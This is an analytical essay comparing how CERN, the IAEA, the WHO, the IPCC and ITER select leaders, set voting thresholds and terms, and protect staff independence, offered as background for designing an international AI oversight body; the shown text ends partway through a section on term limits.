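# How international scientific bodies choose and empower their leaders, and what that suggests for AI oversight

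## The five bodies and the people who lead them

International scientific organisations are bodies that governments set up together to do, check or regulate scientific work. Some run laboratories, some send out inspectors, and some only read and summarise what other scientists have published. People who write about international oversight of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) often speak of a "CERN for AI" or an "IAEA for AI". A multilateral body with the power to inspect or restrict frontier AI exists only as a proposal. Its designers would have to decide how to choose its leader, how long that person would serve, and how much the leader could decide without asking governments first. Governments have settled those questions differently for CERN, the IAEA, the WHO, the IPCC and ITER, and the older of these have been through decades of contests and crises.

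The five bodies have the same basic structure. Member states send delegates to a governing body (an assembly, council or board), which appoints the leader and sets the budget and policy. The permanent staff, who work for the organisation rather than for their governments, form the secretariat.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, sits on the French-Swiss border near Geneva. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and it now has about 25 members. About 2,700 staff run its particle accelerators for many thousands of visiting scientists, on a budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Its best-known accelerator is the Large Hadron Collider, where experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. Mark Thomson, a British particle physicist, became Director-General in January 2026.

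The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and also inspects states to check that they are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, two jobs that are in some tension. Its Statute took effect in 1957, and it has about 180 member states, some 2,500 staff and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, which members top up with voluntary payments. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has been Director General since December 2019. He is also running for UN Secretary-General, so the IAEA post could fall vacant early, though the latest Security Council straw poll did not favour him. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), seven members encouraged his candidacy and eight discouraged it, including three permanent members with a veto.

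The World Health Organization (WHO), based in Geneva, sets health standards and coordinates the response to epidemics and other emergencies. Its Constitution took effect in 1948, and it has more than 190 member states. The United States, for many years its largest funder, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025, and the loss of funding has been severe. *Budget cuts cost nearly 1,300 jobs at WHO*, in The Brussels Times, put the layoffs at 1,282 by June 2026, with about 1,000 more jobs lost through retirements and other departures. The WHO had about 9,400 staff at the start of 2025, so roughly 7,000 remain. Its 2026–2027 budget is about $4.2 billion. The Director-General is Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, a former Ethiopian health minister who took office in 2017. Member states will elect his successor in 2027. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *As WHO Nominations For Next Director-General Close, Six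 Contenders Emerge*, counted six declared contenders in September and warned that there might be others whose names were still sealed.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change and does no research of its own. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. Hundreds of scientists, most of them unpaid for the work, write its long assessments. A secretariat of perhaps fifteen people in Geneva, with a budget of around 10 million Swiss francs a year, supports them. The IPCC's leader is its Chair, Jim Skea, a British energy researcher whom governments elected in July 2023.

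ITER is building an experimental reactor in the south of France that should show whether fusion power is feasible. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the EU's atomic energy community) signed its founding agreement in 2006, and the organisation was established in October 2007. Euratom covers 45.46% of the construction cost and the other six members cover 9.09% each. Members provide much of this as components made by their own industries. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) puts contributions for 2024 at €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind. ITER Organization lists Pietro Barabaschi, who took office in October 2022, as its fourth Director-General.

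ITER is also shrinking. It had 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, according to ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). In the summer of 2026 Barabaschi told staff to expect a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of the organisation's income, and the loss of 6–8% of posts. Renouveau & Démocratie, a union of European Commission staff, reported this in a protest letter, *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). The compulsory terminations took effect on 30 November, so the headcount is now probably a little over 1,000.

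Most of the figures below are round numbers.

| Body | Founded | Members | Staff | Money | Leader in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1954 | About 25 states | About 2,700 | About CHF 1.3 billion a year | Mark Thomson, Director-General |
| IAEA | 1957 | About 180 states | About 2,500 | Over €400 million a year, plus voluntary payments | Rafael Grossi, Director General |
| WHO | 1948 | Over 190 states | About 7,000 after cuts | About $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Director-General |
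| IPCC | 1988 | 195 governments | About 15 | About CHF 10 million a year | Jim Skea, Chair |
| ITER | 2007 | Six states and Euratom | A little over 1,000 after cuts | €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind (2024) | Pietro Barabaschi, Director-General |

### Executive heads and scientific chairs

Thomson, Grossi, Tedros and Barabaschi are executive heads, meaning full-time leaders who run an organisation's staff. They hire people, assign work, spend the budget and answer for the results. At ITER, the Director-General signs the yearly accounts as the officer who authorises spending, and Barabaschi had to carry out the 2026 cuts. At CERN, the Director-General manages the laboratory through departments and proposes members of the directorate, the small group of top directors, to the Council.

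Skea, by contrast, is a scientific chair, an elected scientist who presides over an assessment but commands no large staff. Universities and research institutes continue to pay IPCC authors, so the Chair cannot promote or dismiss them. Even the people who organise the work day to day mostly answer to someone else. The IPCC divides its assessments among three working groups, and each has a technical support unit, a small office that the government of one of the group's co-chairs usually pays for. A scientific chair relies on control of the agenda, the authority to run meetings and whatever standing they already have.

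This affects the risk of capture as well as efficiency. A government with leverage over the IPCC Chair would gain no inspectors, no emergency fund and very few jobs to hand out. The drawback is that nobody at the IPCC could send a team anywhere on a day's notice, which is roughly what the WHO and the IAEA exist to do.

The titles can mislead because governing bodies have chairs too. ITER Organization's *Governance week* (2026) lists Eisuke Tada of Japan as Chair of the ITER Council. Tada presides over the delegates of the seven members but does not run the organisation or lead a scientific assessment.

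### Who decides and who does the work

On paper, the governing body decides and the secretariat carries out its decisions. CERN comes close to this model. Its Council approves the programme of activities, adopts the budget and reviews the spending. CERN's *Our Governance* describes an unusual arrangement in which each member state sends two delegates, one for its government's administration and one for its national scientific interests, who share a single vote. A Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council on the merit of proposed work, and the Council appoints the committee's members for scientific eminence, without regard to nationality.

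The IAEA and the WHO each have two governing bodies. All members meet once a year, in the IAEA's General Conference and the WHO's World Health Assembly, and a smaller board of about 35 meets more often and does much of the steering. The IPCC's governing body is the Panel itself, meaning the governments in plenary session.

In practice, decisions also start with the secretariat, which often drafts what the delegates vote on because it knows the files while delegates come and go. This happened with the ITER cuts. According to Renouveau & Démocratie, ITER's management reportedly proposed shortening the notice period for staff whose contracts it ends. The Council approved the change in June 2026, and at the same meeting it instructed the Director-General to abolish posts. ITER Organization's press release, *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), praises the project's progress but does not mention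 the cuts. An outsider would have had trouble finding out whether the Council or the Director-General was really in charge.

### Staff who take no instructions from governments

The founding treaties of international organisations usually bar staff from taking instructions from governments. The best-known version of this rule is Article 100 of the UN Charter of 1945. Other versions appear in Article 37 of the WHO Constitution, Article VI of the CERN Convention, Article VII of the IAEA Statute and Article 7 of the ITER Agreement. Usually, the leader and staff may not seek or accept instructions from outside the organisation, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

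A Russian or American engineer at ITER therefore owes loyalty to ITER while working there, and can cite the agreement to refuse a request from an official at home. The agreement offers much weaker protection against what might happen after the engineer returns.

Two UN organisations created the IPCC by resolution, so it has no founding treaty. Its few secretariat staff come under UN-style employment rules, but the Chair and the authors are not international civil servants. The IPCC relies on a conflict-of-interest policy for them.

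Several channels of influence lie outside the rule:

- Governments acting together may instruct the leader as much as they like, since that is what a governing body is for. The ITER Council's order to cut posts was perfectly proper in this respect, whatever one thinks of the way management carried it out. The European Commission could object in the Council, but it could not tell Barabaschi what to do.
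- A government can cut its funding without instructing anyone. Nobody in Washington had to telephone a WHO official for the WHO to halve its number of departments.
- Governments choose the leader in the first place, and sometimes choose again when the term ends.
- Some people inside the building have another employer. ITER had 219 "project associates" at the end of 2025, whose home institutes lend them to the project. Such people can take the duty seriously and still have a career to go back to.

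### Three tests

Whether a way of choosing or empowering a leader has worked depends on what people wanted from it. Three goals matter most here, and judging each one takes a different kind of evidence.

A body resists national capture if no state can make it serve that state's interests against its mandate. The best evidence of resistance is a case where a powerful member wanted one answer, the staff published another, and the leader kept the job. Evidence of capture is a leader who loses office for displeasing one government, or a finding that changes after private pressure. Staff nationality is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. Europeans hold 62.6% of ITER's staff posts, well above Europe's share of the cost, but the site is in France and Europeans live nearby. India has only 19 of the 1,092 staff but 152 of the 219 project associates, so who is over-represented depends on which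 list one counts. A worse difficulty is that successful capture leaves few traces. If an organisation never quarrels with its largest funder, its staff may be independent and lucky enough to have avoided a conflict, or they may have learned to avoid certain questions.

A body has continuity if its programme, knowledge and standards survive a change of leader. Signs of success are projects that stay on course through a handover and senior staff who remain afterwards. Long vacancies and abandoned work are signs of failure. A sharp change of plan after a new leader arrives is harder to interpret, because the old plan may have needed replacing. ITER rewrote its entire construction plan after Barabaschi took over, and the Council adopted the overall approach in November 2024. ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report* describes quality problems in sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and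 in its cooling pipes, so keeping to the old plan would have served no purpose.

A body keeps its expertise if it can recruit and retain people able to do its technical work. The evidence for this is who applies, who leaves, and whether outside specialists accept the staff's judgement. Unlike the other two tests, this one has figures available, but they go out of date quickly. ITER's turnover was only 5.5% in 2025, but by the following July the organisation was sending out termination letters.

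The tests can also conflict. A leader who stays for fifteen years provides continuity, but a state that can pressure that leader can do so for all fifteen years.

### What five cases cannot show

The five bodies differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one rule. The WHO has several hundred times as many staff as the IPCC's secretariat, and ITER has seven members while the WHO has more than 190. If CERN has suffered less from national capture than the IAEA, the cause might be the scientific delegates on CERN's Council, or it might be that governments have less at stake in particle physics than in nuclear technology. Comparing the two bodies cannot separate these explanations, and counting which bodies "passed" would hide the problem.

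Two other kinds of evidence are better. When governments change a rule but the body's job and most of its members stay the same, a before-and-after comparison is informative, though other things will have changed too. And the record of a single crisis is sometimes detailed enough to follow step by step and see whether a rule gave someone the power to act or whether that person would have acted anyway.

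All five bodies also still exist, so the sample leaves out failures such as the European Launcher Development Organisation. Several European governments set it up in the 1960s to build a rocket, but it never put a satellite into orbit, and its members closed it in the 1970s. We can't learn from this sample what its leadership rules contributed to that failure, if anything.

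## How leaders are chosen

International bodies choose their heads by taking nominations, cutting them to a shortlist and then voting. Founding texts deal mostly with the vote. CERN's Convention, for instance, sets the majority a new Director-General needs but not who may apply. Member states have filled such gaps with rules of procedure, resolutions and custom, which they can change far more easily than a treaty.

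A supermajority is a voting threshold above one half, such as two thirds. A veto is a single member's power to block a decision, so every member has one under a unanimity rule.

| Body | Founding text | Who puts names forward | Who cuts the list | What vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Convention, Article VI | Individuals apply | A search committee | Two thirds of all member states, in the Council |
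| IAEA | Statute, Article VII | Member states | Nobody, though weak candidates drop out between ballots | The Board of Governors appoints, by two thirds of votes cast, and the General Conference approves |
| WHO | Constitution, Article 31 | Member states | The Executive Board, which nominates up to three | The World Health Assembly, by two thirds at first and a majority in later rounds |
| IPCC | Election rules that the Panel adopted | Governments | Nobody, though only the top two go into a run-off | A majority of the governments voting in plenary |
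| ITER | Agreement, Article 6 | No rule in the Agreement | No rule in the Agreement | All seven members, in the Council |

CERN's rule comes from its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). ITER's rule is in the agreement that the EU published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). Article VII of the IAEA Statute covers only appointment and approval. The two-thirds requirement comes from the Board's own procedure, which the IAEA described in a notice during the 2009 contest.

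CERN and the IAEA both require a two-thirds majority to choose their leader, but they count it differently. CERN counts two thirds of all its member states, so an abstention has the same effect as a no vote. The IAEA's Board counts two thirds of the votes cast, so an abstention reduces the number of yes votes a candidate needs, and in 2009 a single abstention decided who would run the agency.

### Who may put a name forward

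At the IAEA, the WHO and the IPCC, only governments can nominate candidates, so a candidate needs at least one government's support before their record is considered. That government need not be their own. In the current WHO race, Botswana nominated Gevorg Tamamyan, an Armenian oncologist. Sania Nishtar, who heads the vaccine alliance Gavi and was a finalist for the WHO post in 2017, is not known to have found a sponsor. Sassmannshausen cites sources who said that Pakistan, her own country, had not nominated her.

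CERN advertises for its Director-General. The vacancy notice for the term starting in 2026 invited anyone to send a letter and a CV by 31 May 2024, and asked for "outstanding expertise" in particle physics or a closely related field and experience of running something large. Governments still get involved, however. The UK government (2024) publicly backed Mark Thomson on 2 April, two months before the deadline, and noted that member states would vote later in the year. Thomson was also an insider who had been Britain's delegate to the CERN Council since 2018, according to Physics World's *UK particle physicist Mark Thomson selected as next CERN boss* (2024).

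ITER's members chose their first Director-General before they had a rule for choosing one. France and Japan had competed to host the reactor, and Japan gave way in 2005. According to the European Commission, Euratom agreed in return to support a Japanese nominee for Director-General and to transfer work worth about 10% of the construction cost to Japanese suppliers. The parties named Kaname Ikeda of Japan as nominee that November, a year before they signed the agreement, according to CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team*. When every member can block an appointment, members can easily trade support for a nominee for other concessions.

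### Candidates who already work there

Nominations for the next WHO Director-General closed on 24 September 2026. By then six governments had let the WHO publish their candidates' names: Belgium (Hans Kluge), Saudi Arabia (Hanan Balkhy), Qatar (Hanan Al-Kuwari), Indonesia (Budi Gunadi Sadikin), Spain (María Neira) and Botswana (Tamamyan). Under the WHO's rules a government can keep its nomination sealed until the last of the year's regional meetings has ended, so the WHO did not release the full list of seven until the end of October, as Channel Africa's *WHO names seven candidates for Director General* reported. The WHO waits so that all members receive the same translated documents at the same time. But an unannounced candidate can lobby ministries for a month or more without reporters asking questions.

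Two of the candidates were running WHO regions when they entered the race. Kluge has headed the European office since 2020, and Balkhy heads the Eastern Mediterranean office. Regional directors can campaign through their ordinary work, because they control staff and money that health ministers want and spend much of their time with those ministers, whose ministries help decide how countries vote.

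The WHO's code of conduct for the election asks governments and candidates not to misuse institutional positions and resources. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, explains in Global Health Platform's *Enhancing the World Health Organization (WHO) Director-General 2027 Election Process* that the code is a political commitment, because the campaign is not part of the constitutional process. The stricter remedy is to place internal candidates on leave. *WHO Executive Board Adopts Process For Election Of Next Director General* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Guinea supported this when the Board discussed the process in May 2026. Balkhy went on campaign leave on 4 August, nearly three weeks before the WHO listed the Saudi nomination. Kluge's leave was mandatory and had begun by 21 August.

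The objection to candidates taking leave is that someone else has to do their work. If both candidates stay away until the vote in May 2027, deputies will have run two of the WHO's six regions for about nine months while the organisation is losing a large part of its staff.

Leave also removes only some candidates' advantage, because the WHO cannot send a government minister on leave, and Sadikin is Indonesia's serving health minister. At the candidates' forum in November, he cited more than $8.7 billion raised for Indonesia and a call to the president of the Asian Development Bank that supposedly helped the Philippines secure another $1.2 billion. A minister's office is at least as good a platform for campaigning as a regional director's. Still, there is a case for treating the two differently, since only the regional director would be campaigning with the WHO's money.

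### Who cuts the list

Outsiders see little of this step, and it can matter more than the final vote. At CERN, a search committee does it. CERN's *Hundred and Ninety-Second Session of the Council* (2019) lists the ten members of the committee that the Council set up that year. The Scientific Policy Committee elected four of them and its chair was a fifth, so scientific advisers made up at least half. The others included the Council's president and two vice-presidents, and the chair of its Finance Committee.

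In 2024 CERN's search committee put forward three physicists of high standing. Besides the person chosen, Physics World understood that the list included Robbert Dijkgraaf, a theoretical physicist and former Dutch science minister. The third was reportedly Paris Sphicas, a Greek particle physicist. The government delegates could still pick for political reasons, but only from a list that specialists had already checked. That check probably does more to protect expertise at CERN than the two-thirds vote does.

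At the WHO, governments narrow the field of candidates through the 34-member Executive Board. Among these five bodies, this is the only step where a clear rule change allows a before-and-after comparison. Until the reforms of 2012 and 2013, the Board sent the Assembly a single name, which the Assembly always confirmed, so the real choice lay with the few dozen states that happened to be on the Board that year. Burci traces the reforms to a long dispute over whether the post of Director-General should rotate among the regions, which came to a head at the 2010 Assembly. The compromise let the Board nominate up to three people and the whole membership choose among them.

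The first contest under the new rules came in 2017. The Board cut six candidates to three: Tedros, David Nabarro of Britain and Sania Nishtar of Pakistan. In the Assembly's first ballot Tedros won 95 votes, Nabarro 52 and Nishtar 38. Nishtar was eliminated, and in the second ballot Tedros led Nabarro by 121 to 62, one vote short of two thirds. For the third ballot the threshold fell to a majority, and Tedros won by 133 to 50.

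Tedros had also come first in the Board's voting that January, so the old system would probably have produced the same Director-General. But candidates in 2017 had to persuade a wider audience of nearly 190 governments, most of them poor or middle-income, and Tedros ran with the backing of the African Union. He stood unopposed in 2022, so the new process has not been tested again.

### The WHO race for 2027

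The current contest is therefore only the second under these rules. The seven candidates appeared before member states in Geneva on 18 and 19 November. Each had ten minutes to present and fifty for questions. According to Sassmannshausen (2026), in *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline*, they agreed on scientific independence and on shifting work towards countries, but disagreed about money. Sadikin wanted the WHO to help countries borrow from development banks, Neira stressed preventing disease through climate policy, and Balkhy proposed measurable tests of delivery.

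Some of the promises make sense only given the voting rule. Sadikin offered small island states a dedicated team, remote robotics and quick access to emergency funds. These states contribute almost nothing to the WHO's budget, but each has one vote in the Assembly, the same as China.

The Board, however, votes before the full membership, at a meeting from 25 January to 2 February 2027. It first shortens any list of more than five candidates, then interviews those who remain and nominates up to three. At least four of the seven candidates will therefore never go before the full membership, including any who have the support of a hundred ministries but of few Board members.

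Who has a seat on the Board in January therefore matters a good deal. Africa's seven seats belong to Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mozambique, South Sudan and Zimbabwe, and Cullinan notes that three of these are among the ten poorest countries in the world. China took over a Western Pacific seat from Australia in May 2026. In Europe, a regional agreement entitles the permanent members of the UN Security Council to a seat for three years out of every six. Britain now holds such a seat, and France is due to follow. Russia did not get the same treatment. It ran for a seat, lost to Georgia, and complained at the Assembly. The United States has no say because it has withdrawn.

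At most three candidates go on to a second forum on 15 March and then to the Assembly, which meets from 23 to 30 May. The winner takes office on 16 August.

### The vote: one short in Vienna

The IAEA's 2009 election is the best-documented case of a supermajority rule under strain. Mohamed ElBaradei, Director General since 1997, was leaving at the end of November. Japan nominated Yukiya Amano, its ambassador in Vienna, and South Africa nominated Abdul Samad Minty. In *Nuclear watchdog elects Japanese diplomat as its leader*, Damianova described a contest between Western states, which wanted the agency to concentrate on countries such as Iran and Syria, and developing states, which cared more about disarmament and access to nuclear technology.

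The Board has 35 members, and a candidate needs two thirds of the votes cast. That is 24 votes if everyone votes and 23 if one member abstains.

World Nuclear News' *Start again in Vienna* (2009) reports that in March, after a first day without a result, the Board held three more votes. In the first, a head-to-head ballot, Amano led Minty by 23 to 12. Members then voted yes or no on each candidate separately, giving Amano 22 yes votes and Minty 15, with one abstention each time. Amano had fallen one vote short on both kinds of ballot, and the chair invited new nominations.

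On 2 July there were three candidates, because Spain had nominated Luis Echávarri. World Nuclear News' *Amano in the frame for IAEA leadership* (2009) gives the counts:

- In the first ballot Amano had 20 votes, Minty 10 and Echávarri 5.
- Echávarri then dropped out. Three ballots between the other two all ended 23 to 12, and Amano was again one short.
- In a yes-or-no vote on Amano alone, 23 members voted yes and one abstained, so 23 was enough.

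One of Amano's opponents had apparently decided to abstain rather than keep blocking the candidacy. Under CERN's counting rules, the abstention would not have changed the result, and the Board would have had to continue voting. The Board was due to appoint Amano by acclamation the next day, and the General Conference approved the appointment on 14 September.

The two-thirds rule delayed the IAEA's choice by about three months and did not change the winner, since Amano led every head-to-head count. It also did not produce broad consent in any obvious sense, because a third of the Board preferred Minty to the end. But the developing states had shown that they could hold up the appointment, which Amano had reason to remember. The damage did not last, and the Board reappointed him by acclamation in March 2013, according to the IAEA's *Approval of the Appointment of the Director General* (2013).

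### A bare majority in Nairobi, and a quiet one in Geneva

The IPCC sets the lowest voting threshold of the five bodies. Governments met in Nairobi in July 2023 to choose a Chair from four candidates: Jim Skea of Britain, Thelma Krug of Brazil, Jean-Pascal van Ypersele of Belgium and Debra Roberts of South Africa. Skea beat Krug in the run-off with 57% of the vote, 90 to 69. Under the IAEA's two-thirds rule he would have needed 106 votes, and the Panel would have had to vote again, possibly for days, with some delegations due to fly home.

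A loose rule has risks. In 2002 governments used it to replace a sitting Chair whom the United States no longer supported. But the risk is probably acceptable here, because the Chair has so little power. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports by consensus, so the 69 that voted for Krug still had a say over the summaries published under Skea. A loose rule is riskier where the leader can act alone.

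CERN's Council, by contrast, tries to avoid any visible contest. Under its rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), it appoints the Director-General by secret ballot, treats the papers as confidential and normally records only the conclusions of closed meetings. In November 2024 the Council announced that it had selected Thomson. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twentieth Session of the Council* (2024) records that the President reported "convergence" on Thomson in December, before the Council formally appointed him in closed session. The published record has no vote count, so an outsider cannot tell whether Thomson had the support of every member state or of barely two thirds.

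This secrecy means that nobody has to lose in public and no bloc has a tally to resent. CERN also gains time, since Thomson had more than a year before taking office in January 2026, and the vacancy notice had offered the successful applicant a position inside the organisation for 2025. These benefits are not all due to the voting rule. Roughly 25 European states, most of which have worked together on particle physics for decades, would probably reach agreement under almost any rule.

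### The same votes under four rules

The UN Security Council recommends a candidate for Secretary-General, and the 193-member General Assembly then makes the appointment. The Assembly has never rejected the Council's choice. Before a formal vote, the Council holds straw polls in which each of its 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In some rounds the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) use red ballots to show how many potential vetoes each candidate faces. The results are meant to be secret but leak almost at once.

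In the tenth poll, on 30 November 2026, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the eight candidates. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates, Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett of Guyana and Rafael Grossi, who still runs the IAEA, came behind her. The table applies four rules to the figures ABC News published, counting "encourage" as a vote in favor.

| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against | Simple majority (8 of 15) | Two thirds (10 of 15) | Unanimity | Nine votes and no veto (the actual rule) |
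|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grynspan | 11 | 4 | 2 | Passes, with the most votes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Nusseibeh | 8 | 5 | 1 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Rodrigues Birkett | 8 | 5 | 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Grossi | 7 | 8 | 3 | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Grynspan has the most votes, so she would win under a simple majority, and she would be the only candidate to clear two thirds. No one would win under unanimity, and no one wins under the Council's real rule. The veto also changes who is close to winning. Grynspan has more than enough votes but needs two permanent members to drop their opposition. Nusseibeh needs one more vote and one permanent member to drop its opposition. Ten days earlier, seven of the Council's 15 members supported Nusseibeh and six were opposed, including three permanent members. Diplomats now talk mainly about these two candidates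 because of Nusseibeh's gains since then.

The table doesn't show what would happen if the UN changed its rule, because governments cast these votes knowing that the veto exists. A permanent member can mark "discourage" to see what it might be offered, and an elected member can encourage several candidates because it gives up nothing by doing so. If two thirds had been enough, a permanent member that disliked Grynspan would have had to spend the autumn looking for the six votes out of 15 needed to keep her from reaching ten. It might have settled early on somebody else, and other people might have entered the race.

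The Security Council remains deadlocked over the next Secretary-General. After the ninth poll, Massoud (2026) reported in *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* that the US ambassador had called on candidates without enough support to step aside, but eight candidates remained in the tenth poll. António Guterres leaves on 31 December, and no Secretary-General has left without a successor in place. The UN Charter has no provision for such a vacancy, and officials are discussing a temporary extension or a caretaker.

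### Arguments over high thresholds

One way to compare voting thresholds is by the smallest group that can block a candidate. At the IAEA, if everyone votes, that is 12 of the 35 Board members, the number that kept voting for Minty. At CERN it is nine member states, and at ITER it is one member. At the UN, one permanent member of the Security Council can block a candidate, as can any seven of the Council's 15 members by not voting in favour.

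The main argument for keeping that group small is that a leader needs the cooperation of states that would have preferred someone else. IAEA inspectors need to enter countries, and the WHO needs governments to report outbreaks promptly. If a bare majority were enough, the WHO's members could choose a Director-General whom none of its large funders wanted, and the funders could respond by paying less. Richard Gowan, who follows the UN for the International Crisis Group, makes a version of this argument in The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). He does not think the Security Council's process is a rational way to choose a chief diplomat, but says it may be necessary to get a leader the big powers will listen to.

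Consent on the day of the vote may not last. All five permanent members accepted Guterres in 2016, but critics now say he fell out with both Washington and Moscow.

High thresholds also make it hard for one state to install a favourite, which helps against national capture, but they make it easy for one state to block a critic. Which effect matters more depends on the stage. ITER requires unanimity to appoint, replace or extend a Director-General. During a term, no member can remove the Director-General without the agreement of the other six. When the term runs out, any one of the seven can refuse an extension, so a Director-General who wants a second term has a reason to avoid annoying any of them as the date approaches.

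Critics of high thresholds say they cause deadlock, as happened at the UN in 2026 and the IAEA in 2009. They also say high thresholds favour bland compromise candidates, reasoning that anyone with a record has offended somebody, but the evidence for this is weaker. Amano, Tedros and Guterres each led from the first round and eventually won, so in those contests the threshold delayed the front-runner but did not change the winner. Compromise candidates did win in 1981. China kept vetoing Kurt Waldheim's bid for a third term as Secretary-General, the United States kept vetoing Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania, and after several weeks the Council turned to Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, a Peruvian diplomat who had hardly campaigned. The same year, after Western and developing states split over two other candidates, the IAEA chose Hans Blix of Sweden, who stayed for 16 years and was not bland, so a compromise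 candidate can turn out well. Nobody can measure how many strong candidates never stand because they expect a veto.

Some rules reduce the risk of deadlock while still requiring consent. CERN's founders let the Council postpone an appointment and name an acting head, so a failed vote need not leave the laboratory without anyone in charge. The WHO first requires two thirds of the vote, which gives the leading candidate a reason to seek support beyond their own bloc. In later ballots it accepts a majority, so that a minority cannot block the choice indefinitely. One weakness is that a front-runner who knows the threshold will drop may wait instead of seeking broader support. The WHO's 2017 election took three ballots in one afternoon. The Security Council, by contrast, keeps the same threshold however many ballots it holds.

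## Length of term, renewal and rotation

A vote settles who leads a body, and the rules on terms settle how soon the leader needs those voters again. Three different practices go by the name of rotation, and arguments about one often slide into another:

- A term limit caps how long one person may hold the post.
- Nationality rotation passes the post between countries or regions, usually by custom.
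- Team turnover replaces the senior people around the leader when the leader changes.

A body can set a fixed term for its leader without limiting renewal or rotating the post among countries. The IAEA has no term limit, and two Swedes in succession ran it for 36 years. Bodies also differ in how much of their leadership can change at once. IPCC governments elect the Chair together with the 33 other scientists who steer each assessment, so most of the leadership can change at one meeting. A new WHO Director-General picks the senior team in Geneva but inherits six regional directors, whom the regions choose on their own schedules.

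### Terms on paper and in practice

| Body | Length of term | Renewal | Years that past leaders served |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Five years by habit | No limit in the Convention | Usually 5; Schopper 8, Heuer 7, Gianotti 10 |
| IAEA | Four years | No limit | Cole 4, Eklund 20, Blix 16, ElBaradei 12, Amano nearly 10 |
| WHO | Five years | Once | Chisholm 5, Candau 20, Mahler 15, Nakajima 10, Brundtland 5, Lee 3, Chan just over 10 |
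| IPCC | One assessment cycle, about five to seven years | One term, under rules of 2011 | Bolin 9, Watson 5, Pachauri nearly 13, Lee nearly 8 |
| ITER | Five years | Once, for up to five more, if all seven members agree | Ikeda nearly 3, Motojima nearly 5, Bigot 7 |

Under CERN's Convention, the Council appoints a Director-General for "a defined period", so it can set the length of the term to suit the work. It extended Rolf-Dieter Heuer's term by two years, which kept him in office through the Large Hadron Collider's first long shutdown and its restart at higher energy. Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN from 2016 to 2025, was the first Director-General to get a second full term.

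Since 1957, Article VII of the IAEA Statute has set a four-year term with no limit on renewals. According to InDepthNews, Sigvard Eklund served five terms, Hans Blix four and Mohamed ElBaradei three. Tenures have therefore become shorter without any amendment, probably because governments' idea of an acceptable length has changed. The WHO also had long tenures, with Marcolino Candau of Brazil and Halfdan Mahler of Denmark leading it for 35 years between them. The Assembly wrote a two-term limit into its rules only in the 1990s, after Hiroshi Nakajima had won a second term against American and European opposition, amid reports that Japan had used aid and trade to gather votes for him.

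### Whose turn it is

None of the five founding texts requires the post to move between countries, but governments notice which countries have held it. The IAEA's first head, Sterling Cole, was an American. According to InDepthNews, Cold War rivalry then led members to look for someone from a neutral country, and they chose Eklund, a Swede, though the Soviet Union still objected. Blix, another Swede, followed. In 1991, according to the IAEA record, a Philippine delegate complained to the agency's General Conference that all the Directors General had come from just two countries, and claimed to know of three qualified people in a single African country. Six years later ElBaradei, an Egyptian, took over, and the post has since gone to Japan and Argentina.

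Since 1981 every Director-General of CERN has come from Germany, Britain, France or Italy, the four largest contributors, and no two in a row have come from the same country. ITER's four heads have all come from Japan or Europe, the two sides that competed to host the reactor. The second of two successive Japanese heads left in 2015, after an outside assessment had found serious failings in the project's management.

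The WHO settled its dispute over regional rotation by widening the vote, without adopting a formal rota. The first Director-General elected under the new rules was also the first from Africa. No one from the Eastern Mediterranean or South-East Asian regions has held the post. Two of the current candidates, Hanan Balkhy and Hanan Al-Kuwari, come from the Eastern Mediterranean.

Rotation of this kind usefully prevents one state from treating a post as its own. It also makes nationality a qualification, which shrinks the field before anyone has assessed the candidates. Because the custom is unwritten, governments can set it aside when enough of them want to. Al Majalla's *Rafael Grossi* describes a tradition of passing the UN Secretary-General's post between regions, and many diplomats thought 2026 was Latin America's turn. Lana Nusseibeh, of the United Arab Emirates, has nonetheless become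 a front-runner.

### Why a second term might bend a leader

Term limits rest mainly on an argument that a leader who can be reappointed will court the people who reappoint. It takes five premises:

1. The leader wants another term.
2. Some identifiable states can grant it or block it.
3. Those states care how the leader handles a particular question, and can see how the leader handled it.
4. The leader had room to handle it differently.
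5. The leader expects those states to remember when they vote.

If all five premises hold, the leader has a motive to favour those states regardless of the evidence. Nobody has to make a threat, because the leader can count the likely votes. The premises do not prove that the leader will act on this motive, since some people care more about their reputation among other scientists or about their own conscience.

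How many of the premises hold depends a good deal on the body's design. An IAEA safeguards report concerns a named state and goes out under the Director General's name, so governments know whom to blame. An IPCC Chair has so little room to change a finding that courting governments would achieve little. CERN's decisions rarely affect anything a foreign ministry cares about.

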